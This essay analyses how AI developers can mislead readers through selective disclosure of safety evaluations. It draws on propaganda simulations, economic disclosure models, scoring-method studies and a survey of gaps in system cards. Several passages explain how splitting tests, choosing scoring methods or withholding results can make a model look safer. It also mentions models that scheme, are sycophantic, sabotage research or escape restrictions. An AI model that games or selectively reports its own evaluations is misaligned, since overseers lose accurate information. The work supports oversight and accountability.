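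When studies are larger, with 100 patients each, only about 13% go against B. The propagandist's total influence hardly changes, because the misleading studies are rarer but each is more persuasive. But each honest scientist now has ten times as much influence, so a policymaker needs to hear from only two of them to counter the propagandist. With 1,000 patients, fewer than one study in a thousand goes against B, and the propagandist has almost nothing to share. The simulations showed the same general pattern, except when B was only very slightly better than A. In that case, larger studies produced misleading results more often across the sizes tested.

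It also helps if the truth is more obvious. If B works 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-patient studies go against it.

Having more scientists in the field often does not make policymakers' beliefs more accurate. If a policymaker still listens to the same few, the extra scientists mainly supply the propagandist with more misleading results. A long scientific debate can also be harmful, because when the propagandist sways policymakers more than the scientists do, every further round makes the policymakers' beliefs worse. Earlier simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that scientists often do better by reaching agreement slowly, so the public may be harmed by a delay that helps scientists.

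### Running many studies and publishing a few

In the second version, called biased production, the propagandist runs studies of B by the same honest methods as everyone else but publishes only those that favour A. Antidepressant makers did much the same when they left disappointing trials unpublished.

A propagandist with more money can run more studies and so do more damage, but the damage also depends on how the propagandist divides the money among studies. Weatherall and colleagues give the extreme case of a propagandist who can afford to test 1,000 patients. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. But if the propagandist treats each patient as a separate study and publishes only the failures, policymakers will see about 450 studies, and B will have failed in all of them.

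The same holds on a smaller scale. Suppose ten scientists each test ten patients per round, and together they report an average of ten more successes than failures to a policymaker who listens to all of them. The propagandist can afford to test 50 patients per round and publishes only studies in which failures outnumber successes. If all 50 patients are in one study, the published results contain an average of about one more failure than success per round, because most of the time there is nothing to publish. Splitting the patients into five studies of ten raises this average excess to about four. With 50 studies of one patient each, it is more than 22, easily enough to outweigh the scientists' results.

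In this version, adding scientists always helps policymakers, because the propagandist no longer uses the scientists' results. In both versions, it helps policymakers to listen to more scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues found that selective sharing is often more effective than biased production, even though biased production lets the propagandist add new studies to the literature. This is especially true when many scientists are working on a hard question with small studies. Selective sharing also costs little, and the results come from scientists with no stake in the matter. They also argue that fraud is usually unnecessary, because chance already produces true results that point the wrong way, and someone who publishes those can't be caught fabricating anything.

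Selective reporting can mislead readers even when no one intends it to. In another version of the model, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one study on each side of the question in every round. Policymakers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had shared every study. On average across runs, their beliefs were never more accurate than if the journalist had picked two studies at random.

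A frontier developer can engage in biased production more easily than most companies, because it runs most of the tests of its own models and few outsiders have similar access. It also engages in selective sharing when it quotes a favourable outside evaluation and ignores a worse one. The lesson about small studies applies to how a developer divides up its tests. If it tests a model on 1,000 dangerous requests and calculates one overall score, it can only publish or withhold that score. If it divides the requests into 50 topics and treats each as a separate evaluation, it can leave out the ten worst results without publishing a false number.

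### What happens if readers are more suspicious

The simulation makes two assumptions that help the propagandist. Policymakers may count the same study twice if they hear about it from both the scientist and the propagandist, and they take whatever the propagandist shares at face value.

Weatherall and colleagues defend the double counting as realistic because people tend to give more weight to evidence they hear repeatedly. When they ran the simulation without it, the results were similar in kind, but the propagandist was weaker, particularly against policymakers who listened to many scientists. In the example with 20 scientists and ten-patient studies, a policymaker needs to hear from nine scientists without the double counting, rather than 16, which is still a lot for a busy official.

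The second assumption, which matters more, is that the policymakers are what economists call selection-naive. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) formally describes such a reader, who processes the available evidence carefully but doesn't consider how it was selected. A fully rational reader would also consider how likely the sender was to publish or withhold each result. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust for filtered evidence in this way, but leave the question to future work. They warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

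In a simple case, one can calculate how much the adjustment would help. Suppose 20 scientists have each tested B on ten patients, and the propagandist passes on only the five studies that went against B, three with four successes and two with three. A naive policymaker who starts at even odds and hears only from the propagandist will conclude that the odds are about 17 to 1 against B. A second policymaker also starts at even odds, but knows that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist always shares every unfavourable one. She can infer that each of the other 15 had at least five successes, which is considerably more likely if B is the better treatment. Including this evidence brings her odds to about 24 to 1 in favour of B, which is in fact the better treatment.

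But she can't tell whether the evidence favours B just from knowing that the propagandist is selective. She also needs to know how many studies there were. If there had been only ten, the same five unfavourable studies would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 against B.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a related conclusion about fully rational readers. A sender runs one experiment in public and can then run more in private, publishing only the results it likes. If the reader knows the maximum number of private experiments the sender could run, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by publishing that many results, even if some of the experiments are uninformative. The sender may have no way to prove this if the reader doesn't know the maximum.

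Being able to run experiments in private can also hurt the sender. Dai and colleagues show that when the reader is uncertain enough about the number of experiments, and the sender could gain by running more in private, the sender does worse than if it could have committed to running no others. The reader suspects that unfavourable results exist and discounts the published one. This suspicion protects readers, but it could also lead them to discount the results of an AI developer that has withheld nothing.

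Suspicious readers may also be wrong to take a few published bad results as a sign that a developer isn't hiding others, because a developer that understands its readers would publish some on purpose. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the best strategy for someone choosing which data to disclose is approximately to make a claim, possibly an inflated one, and back it with a large body of real data that looks as it would if the claim were true. In the example of the ten passes, a safe model fails one test in 20, so a developer that wanted an unsafe model to look safe could publish 19 passes and one failure, which might seem more honest than 20 passes.

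### Choosing a method that gives the right answer

A developer that publishes every test it runs can still mislead readers through design bias, choosing a study's methods to make a favourable result more likely without falsifying anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) takes its main examples from social media companies.

True results can mislead when researchers require stronger evidence for harms than for benefits. In a 2010 paper on whether Facebook use was associated with greater well-being, the company's researchers accepted results that luck alone would produce up to 10% of the time. Later studies of possible harms during the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. In one, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower among people who stopped using the platform. Luck alone would produce a difference that large 1.5% of the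 time, but the researchers had tested many outcomes. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to 7.6%, so they judged the effect not significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that, by the well-being paper's standard, the result would have counted as evidence that the platform altered how people voted.

The inconsistency is real, but it is weak evidence that Meta, Facebook's owner, was being strategic. The papers appeared more than a decade apart and had different authors. The election studies were collaborations with outside academics, and correcting for multiple outcomes is good practice, as the cherry-picking formula shows. Meta's researchers used the ordinary 5% threshold for another benefit, higher voter turnout. Still, someone who read only the conclusions would learn that the platform had a proven benefit and no proven effect on votes, but not that researchers had applied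 different standards to the two findings.

Other design choices are harder to spot. Many experiments on social media ask people to give it up for a few weeks and then check whether they feel better. If the harm builds up over years, a few weeks may not undo it. The participants also still live among people who use social media, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Researchers at Twitter tested whether fact-checking notes reduced the spread of misleading posts, and found that people engaged less with a post after it received a note. But most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared, so the effect on total sharing would have looked much smaller.

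A company can also try several designs in private and announce only the one that works best. Even if it then publishes its plan in advance and follows it exactly, the result is still selected, because the company chose the design after seeing how each one performed.

### How the scoring method can change a safety finding

AI safety tests offer at least as many choices. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much some of these choices matter, using six leading models and 60,112 scored answers. The study mainly tested whether models behave less safely inside a scaffold, software that organises a model's work, for instance by splitting a task into steps or having a second copy of the model criticise the first.

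In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. One set of questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

| Model | Answers resisting sycophancy, multiple choice | Answers resisting sycophancy, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
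| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic could each truthfully report that its model was the least sycophantic of the five by choosing the test format that favoured it. Across the three safety benchmarks in this experiment, the average score was between about 5 and 20 percentage points higher in the open-ended format than in the multiple-choice one. Some of this difference may come from a lenient judge, because another language model judged the open-ended answers while software matched the multiple-choice ones to an answer key. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models behaved more safely. A reader who sees a single percentage in a system card can't separate the model's behaviour from the method of measuring it.

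Even a minor rule about how to count unreadable answers can reverse a result. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.6 points lower with one scaffold than without it when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but 0.6 points higher when he left them out.

The scoring method made the biggest difference on a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. A cheap way to score such a test is to have software search each answer for phrases typical of a refusal, and the alternative is to have a language model judge whether the answer is a refusal. If a model discusses a request at length before declining, the keyword method may wrongly count the discussion as partial help. On 11,622 answers, Gringras found that the two methods agreed only modestly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

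Gringras then compared the two methods on five exploratory findings and concluded that the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. A 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement was zero when the language model did the scoring. A 14.2-point fall in a measure of how DeepSeek's model handled borderline requests became a rise of 3.6 points. The rate at which information appeared to leak between steps of a scaffold was 39.3% with the keyword method and 4.4% with the language model. A finding about differences between the models' styles of refusal needed refining. The fifth finding, that models refused harmless requests less often under one of the scaffolds, was largely unchanged. Gringras labels the first two findings "reversed", although the first disappeared and only the second changed direction.

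The language model may still have been wrong sometimes. A second model, judging a sample of the same answers, agreed with it about 95% of the time, but a third agreed much less on a smaller sample, and no human rescored the answers without knowing the earlier verdicts. The study's tests cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, so it is unclear whether tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, are equally sensitive to how researchers score them.

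The choice of method could not have produced just any result. One scaffold, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. In the main robustness check, the drop remained statistically significant in all 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers. However, part of the drop came from the test itself, because splitting the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options. When Gringras put the options back on two of the benchmarks, four of the five models he retested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing.

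Gringras registered a plan to use a language model as the judge, but an earlier version of the paper used the keyword method instead. He reports the mistake in the current version, along with the results from both methods. A developer that made the same choice in an unregistered internal test could publish the keyword result accurately and in full, and nobody outside the company would know that another method gave a different answer.

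## What should a reader infer when a result is missing?

A careful reader, unlike the policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation, can treat a missing result as evidence by asking what sort of developer would have kept quiet. Economists have studied this question since the late 1970s, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their products than buyers do.

### Why silence should give a bad result away

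Suppose every developer runs the same safety test, scored from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean a safer model, and every score is equally likely. Each developer must either publish its true score or publish nothing. Readers know all this, and every developer wants them to think its model is as safe as possible.

If nobody published, readers would assume that each model had the average score, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would therefore gain by publishing. Once they had, readers would know that the silent developers all had 50 or less, and would lower their estimate for them to 25. A developer with a score of 40, which had no reason to publish while readers assumed 50, would now publish too. The estimate for those still silent would fall to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish. Readers who follow this reasoning to the end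 treat a missing score as a zero.

Economists call this process unraveling. The classic statements are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and a paper by Paul Milgrom from the same year. If unraveling worked reliably, nobody would need to force companies to disclose anything, because they would do it out of self-interest.

In practice, voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, give several examples. Many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well, and many foods carried no nutritional information until the law required it.

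### What unraveling needs

Readers must be able to trust what a developer does publish. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, counts a seller's own report as disclosure only if someone independent could verify it. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they can't rerun a test with secret questions, or one the developer ran on a version without safeguards. But a developer caught inventing a score would face serious trouble, so safety evaluations partly meet this condition.

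Readers must also agree on which results are good. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when a product has several qualities and buyers want different things, a firm may withhold information even if disclosure is free and its product is good. Readers of safety results often differ like this too. A model that refuses nearly every request about malware may please a regulator but put off a security company that analyses malware. A high score on a hacking test may please the company but worry the regulator. A developer that can't please both may prefer to leave the result out.

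Companies also consider their next product when deciding what to publish. Jin and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work in which a company withholds even a good result, because publishing it would make it harder to explain withholding results later. A developer that reports a test in one system card invites questions if it omits the test from the next.

The other conditions fail more seriously for safety evaluations. Readers usually don't know whether a developer has a result to publish, they may not be suspicious enough when the developer says nothing, and publishing can be costly or even dangerous.

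### When readers don't know whether the test was run

In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye analysed a company that may or may not have news. A company can't prove that it has no news, so one with bad news can keep quiet and pretend to have none.

Suppose now that scores run from 0 to 1, again with every score equally likely, and that a developer has a result with probability q. A developer without one may have run out of staff time. A developer with a result publishes it if the score is above a threshold t and hides it if the score is below t.

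A reader who sees no result has to consider two possibilities. With probability 1 − q, the developer has no result, and the best guess at what its model would have scored is 1/2. With probability qt, it is hiding a score somewhere between 0 and t, which on average is t/2. The reader's estimate for a silent developer is therefore

[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

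(1 − q)(1 − 2t) = qt²

Adding (1 − q)t² to both sides turns this into (1 − q)(1 − t)² = t². Taking square roots and solving for t gives

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If q is 0.75, the square root of 1 − q is 0.5 and t is 1/3. We can check this against the developers who stay silent. A quarter of all developers have no result, and another quarter (a third of the remaining three-quarters) are hiding one. The first group's results would average 1/2 if they had any, and the second group's average 1/6, so the average across both groups is 1/3, which equals t.

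| Probability that the developer has a result | Scores that stay hidden | Chance that a silent developer is hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 50% |
| 96% | Below 0.17 | 80% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |

The exact figures depend on all scores being equally likely, but the pattern is more general. According to *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), Dye's model always has a single threshold, which is below the average score and falls as the company becomes more likely to have information.

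These readers' estimates are right on average but wrong for individual developers. When q is 0.75, they estimate a score of 0.33 for a developer that is hiding a score of 0.05. They also estimate 0.33 for a developer that never ran the test, although its model would score 0.5 on average, because they can't distinguish it from developers hiding low scores.

A developer can hide less when readers know which tests it ran. If it published a list of its tests, even without results, q would rise to 1 for every test on the list and the original unraveling argument would apply again. Without a list, readers can still roughly estimate q. It is high for an inexpensive, standard test that the developer reported for its last model or promised in its safety framework, and low for an elaborate new experiment. A missing result should therefore worry readers much more in the first case.

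Even a small doubt about whether a test took place lets a developer hide many bad results, because the score below which results stay hidden depends on the square root of that doubt. Cutting the doubt from 25% to 4% only halves the range of hidden scores. Readers would have to be about 99.99% sure that the developer had a result for only the worst 1% of scores to stay hidden. The worst scores matter most for safety, and they stay hidden longest as doubt shrinks.

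A developer can also lower q by not running the test. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 paper in which sellers avoid testing their products so that nobody can later demand the results. A list of completed tests doesn't protect readers against this unless they also have a view on which tests a responsible developer should run.

Readers also need to know which tests a developer ran, not only that it ran many. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies a chain of people, such as parents and children, who each receive some evidence from the person before, add a piece of their own and choose what to pass on. Nobody knows how much evidence the others had. In this model, people become more selective as communication becomes more reliable, and in the limit they pass on only the most favourable kind of evidence. This happens because each good item makes the listener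 suspect that the speaker left out another run of bad ones, so an item has to be very good to be worth mentioning. It can't happen in Dye's model, where the company has at most one result and so has nothing left to hide after publishing it. A developer with an unknown number of results is closer to Antić and Pei's case, which is a reason to ask for an itemised list of tests rather than a general assurance that testing was extensive.

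### How suspicious people are in practice

In Dye's model, readers draw exactly the right conclusion from silence. Jin and colleagues tested whether real people do the same. They recruited 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory to play 45 rounds of a game in pairs. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

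Everyone knew these rules, so the conditions for unraveling were met. Senders should have reported every number except perhaps 1, and receivers who saw no report should have guessed 1.

The researchers ran the game in three ways. Some players kept one role throughout and got no feedback. Others switched roles at random, also without feedback. The rest switched roles and learned the secret number and their earnings after every round.

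| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender skipped | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess when the sender skipped | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

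Without feedback, most senders whose number was 2 did not report it. Receivers who saw no report guessed about 2.25 on average, so these senders did slightly better by hiding their number. When asked what receivers had been guessing, senders gave answers close to the truth.

Receivers understood senders less well. In the groups without feedback, they thought senders had reported a 2 only about 27% of the time, when the true figure was about 42%, so they overestimated how many of the unreported numbers were 2s. They did infer something from silence. A receiver who inferred nothing would have guessed 3, and on average receivers made about 60% of the correction they should have made from that guess. However, the researchers estimated that most individuals were close to either fully sceptical or fully naive.

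Feedback eventually eliminated most of the error. Receivers who got feedback overestimated the missing numbers by about 0.3 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.03 in the last 15. Receivers with fixed roles and no feedback overestimated them by 0.51 at the start and 0.59 at the end.

Other remedies did little. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by ten for one extra decision, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. Showing some players how often senders in their session had reported each number did not improve those players' guesses. This suggests that telling readers in general terms that companies hide bad results may not make them sceptical enough about a particular missing result.

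Readers of safety publications get very little of the kind of feedback that worked. Dranove and Jin note that buyers often can't connect a bad outcome with a defective product, as when a hospital patient can't tell whether the staff were to blame. Similarly, someone who loses money to a fraudster is unlikely to discover that a chatbot wrote the messages, let alone that its developer had an unpublished test of how readily it would do so. Readers also face a harder problem than the players, who knew that there was a number. But many readers of system cards are specialists with some practice at spotting gaps, so they may be less trusting than the students were.

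A missing result is grounds for suspicion only when someone left it out because of what it showed. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people decided whether to delegate tasks to AI systems, some of which were poor. Some participants saw each system's accuracy but not a second score for the quality of its data. This partial information helped them enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But the researchers had withheld the data-quality score for every system, whatever its value, so participants could infer nothing about a system from its absence.

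### When publishing is costly or dangerous

A developer may have a good reason to withhold a result. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats every such reason as a cost that the company knows and outsiders can only guess at. The cost might be a lawsuit, the price of having someone verify the result, or an advantage handed to a competitor. In the model, a company publishes only if its result, minus the cost, is better than what readers would assume from silence.

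In the simplest case, publishing has a fixed cost that everyone knows. If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and publishing costs the equivalent of 0.1, developers hide every score below 0.2. A developer that scores exactly 0.2 does equally well either way, because publishing is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and readers assume that a silent developer has the average hidden score, which is also 0.1.

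Readers can infer less from a missing result when some companies have more to lose by publishing than others. Some companies withhold good results because they would lose a lot by publishing them. Others publish bad results because they would lose more by withholding them, for instance if they could be penalised for doing so.

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that Dye's model is a special case of theirs, in which the cost is either zero or prohibitive. A developer that can't publish a result has the same effect on readers' inferences as one that doesn't have it. Suppose everyone knows that a developer ran a biological-weapons test, but readers think there is a 25% chance that publishing the result would be too dangerous, whatever the score. Developers that face no such danger can then hide any score below 1/3, just as they could when there was a 25% chance that no result existed, because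 readers can't tell them apart from developers with a legitimate reason not to publish.

For biological and cyber tests, whether a result is safe to publish can depend on the score. A finding that a model gives no useful help with a pathogen is fairly safe to publish, while a finding that it does help, with the details of how, may not be. Suppose that higher scores mean safer models, that readers know the developer ran the test, and that only scores below 0.2 are too dangerous to publish. Developers with higher scores don't have this reason to stay silent, so unraveling leads them all to publish, since readers would otherwise assume they had scored lower. Readers can then conclude that any silent developer scored below 0.2, which is reason for alarm even if the developer was right to withhold the result.

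A publication cost also doesn't always stop unraveling. Bertomeu and colleagues show that if extremely bad results are common enough, readers will judge a silent company so harshly that it prefers to pay a moderate cost and publish. This might apply to tests for catastrophic risks, but only if readers penalise silence that heavily, and the laboratory evidence suggests they may not.

Most of the danger in publishing a safety test comes from its details, which a developer can usually separate from the overall finding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, warns that publishing exact prompts could make misuse easier. It could also spoil the test, since developers might train later models on the prompts. The paper proposes publishing aggregate results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers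 controlled access to the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside assessors could publish standard ratings and keep control of the report, while giving developers a limited time to request redactions. With arrangements like these, a developer could rarely cite dangerous details as a reason to withhold the broad result or the fact that it ran a test.

Redaction works better if someone independent can confirm that the developer removed only what was dangerous. At the end of 2025, no leading developer had promised to allow this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave all 12 companies it covered a zero for committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

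However, publishing even a bare finding can do harm if it reveals how advanced the developer's research is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It withheld the details of unfixed flaws, but competitors still learned that it had a model capable of finding them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of a laboratory with verified evidence of a hazard. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories lose the most when rivals speed up, so they are the most likely to keep quiet.

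In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard publish a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The figures are illustrative, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed any competitor's plans. But if real laboratories behave this way, those with the most capable models are the least likely to warn the public about hazards they find.

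Ding then adds a confidential channel that lets a laboratory warn defenders without its rival finding out. The share of laboratories that warn someone rises to 31% among the advanced ones and 33% among the others, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much as with public warnings alone. But about a third of the advanced laboratories that report a hazard now do so only in private, and the public can't distinguish them from laboratories that found nothing or told nobody.

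## What have frontier developers left out of their safety publications?

Frontier developers' safety publications have four kinds of gap. A company may release a model with no safety report, or publish the report weeks after the public starts using the model. A published report may lack a test that other developers run, or give a score without the details needed to interpret it. There are many examples of each since 2025, but in most of them nothing indicates that the company left something out because of what it showed. The most direct allegations that a company did this concern research papers and internal studies, not system cards.

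### Missing and late reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it called the model its most capable yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

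On April 2 a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The company did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had also tested it. Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. It explained the delay to the news site TechCrunch by saying that the release was experimental and that a card would come once the model was generally available. But the public was already using the model, and the White House pledge covered major public releases whatever the company called them.

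OpenAI had done much the same in February, when it launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in late August.

Late reports are weak evidence of selective release, because a company that wanted to hide a bad result would be unlikely to publish it three weeks later. Delays could still be selective if companies took longer over worse results, but a handful of cases is too few to tell. Haste is a more likely explanation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes staff and outside testers working under intense time pressure to meet commercial launch dates. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan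 and Kahn that companies that can't keep their most basic safety promises are releasing models too quickly.

The GPT-4.1 case is harder to judge. The White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, so OpenAI arguably kept to the pledge's wording. But OpenAI itself decided that the model fell outside the pledge, and readers had no safety results to check that decision against.

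### Reports on the main releases of 2026

By 2026 the largest American developers usually published a report with each major model. California law now requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the time they deploy a new frontier model. How much readers learn from these summaries will depend partly on how California applies the law, which is the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

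The most detailed comparison of these reports is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine companies and uses public evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. It found that the reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark included tests for dangerous capabilities. For xAI, it used the November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1.

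OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released new models within a week of each other around the start of September. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, observe that most models now come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations and system cards. OpenAI even published a card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to existing models. It has sections on jailbreaks, mental-health conversations and whether the models deceive users.

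The reports that leave out the most now come from companies outside the United States. The Future of Life Institute looked for tests of five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. It found none for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or the French company Mistral's Large 3. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. But the company presented the score as an achievement and drew no conclusion about risk.

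These companies may not have run such tests, or may have run them without publishing any results. Either way, they have not selectively published reassuring results, because their reports contain none. Chinese companies may have published no results partly because no binding national rule in China specifically requires tests for these dangers.

A report that is on time for the public can also come too late for the developer's own staff, who may already have used the model widely. A model that sabotages research or escapes its restrictions could do so before launch. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and that those tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Anthropic partly addresses these pre-launch risks in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report has a section on unreleased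 models and assesses one model under the name "Model 2", which tells readers something about its risks without identifying it.

### Tests that are missing

The table shows which tests the Future of Life Institute found in the five most substantial sets of reports. A "no" means that the institute found no mention of the test, though the company may have run it.

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) |
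|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheming or deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception only |
| Manipulating people | Yes | No | Yes | No | Sycophancy only |
| Human uplift trial | No | No | No | No | No |
| Some tests on a version with safeguards removed or reduced | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

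In a human uplift trial, researchers give some people access to a model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups perform a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for it. This comes closer than any quiz to measuring what a would-be attacker could achieve. None of the nine companies reported such a trial for the model the institute examined, though some had reported trials of earlier models. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6. An outside laboratory tested whether several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with practical laboratory work. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since its GPT-5 system card.

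There are good reasons to think that Anthropic did not run a trial with human participants for Opus 4.7, although it is usually worrying when a company reports a test for one model and drops it for the next. Anthropic states in the Opus 4.7 card that its evidence was limited to expert red-teaming, long tasks and tests of knowledge and skill. Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, and Anthropic could already compare the new model with a more capable one, Claude Mythos Preview. So it probably did not leave the trial out because of a result. Anthropic still has weaker evidence without the trial, and it concedes that it is hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 can give serious help with known biological and chemical weapons, so it applied protections as though the model could.

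Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run campaigns to suppress votes or polarise voters, and Google ran an experiment to measure how far Gemini could change human participants' beliefs. OpenAI reported no comparable manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, having removed persuasion from the list of dangers in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. That was long before it had any results for GPT-5.5, so those results can't have influenced the decision. Earlier models' results might have, because OpenAI had been testing them for persuasion until then, but readers would need the company's internal discussions to find out. Meta's report covers social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving up money or access, but not manipulation more broadly.

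xAI reported no test of whether Grok 4.1 could automate AI research, and it did not assign the model to a risk level. One of the index's reviewers described its assessment as having "gaping holes". Nothing published indicates whether xAI ran further tests.

### Why developers should test with and without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add software that blocks such requests or the answers to them. They can run a safety test on the protected model that customers use or on a version without these protections. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers need both results because either can mislead on its own.

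If a developer tests a model only with its safeguards on, readers can't tell whether it refuses to answer dangerous questions or is unable to. A model that can correctly answer 75 out of 100 dangerous questions but refuses nine in ten of them will answer seven or eight correctly. A model that has no safeguards but can answer almost none of the questions might get the same score. But someone who gets around the first model's safeguards could get ten times as many correct answers. People regularly find ways around safeguards. They may also steal the model, or retrain it through a service that the developer sells. If the developer lets anyone download the model, people can take their time removing the safeguards.

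When a developer tests only the unprotected version, readers learn what the model could do but not how often the product on sale would do it. If the model has little relevant knowledge, they also learn nothing about whether the company's safeguards would work on a more capable successor.

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, reviewed what six developers had published, mostly about models from 2024. They found that only OpenAI, in its system card for o1, gave detailed results for the model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude for help with weapons but did not define the term or report results for the protected model. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only on the protected model. It said the model refused more often than its predecessors but not how often, while selling a service that let customers retrain the model on any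 data they liked.

Meta published only one sentence about its chemical and biological testing of Llama 3.1, stating that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. Readers could not tell which version it had tested. In separate hacking tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. Alibaba published brief results for the protected model only, and DeepSeek published none. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK institute had mainly tested protected models, perhaps because companies gave them no others.

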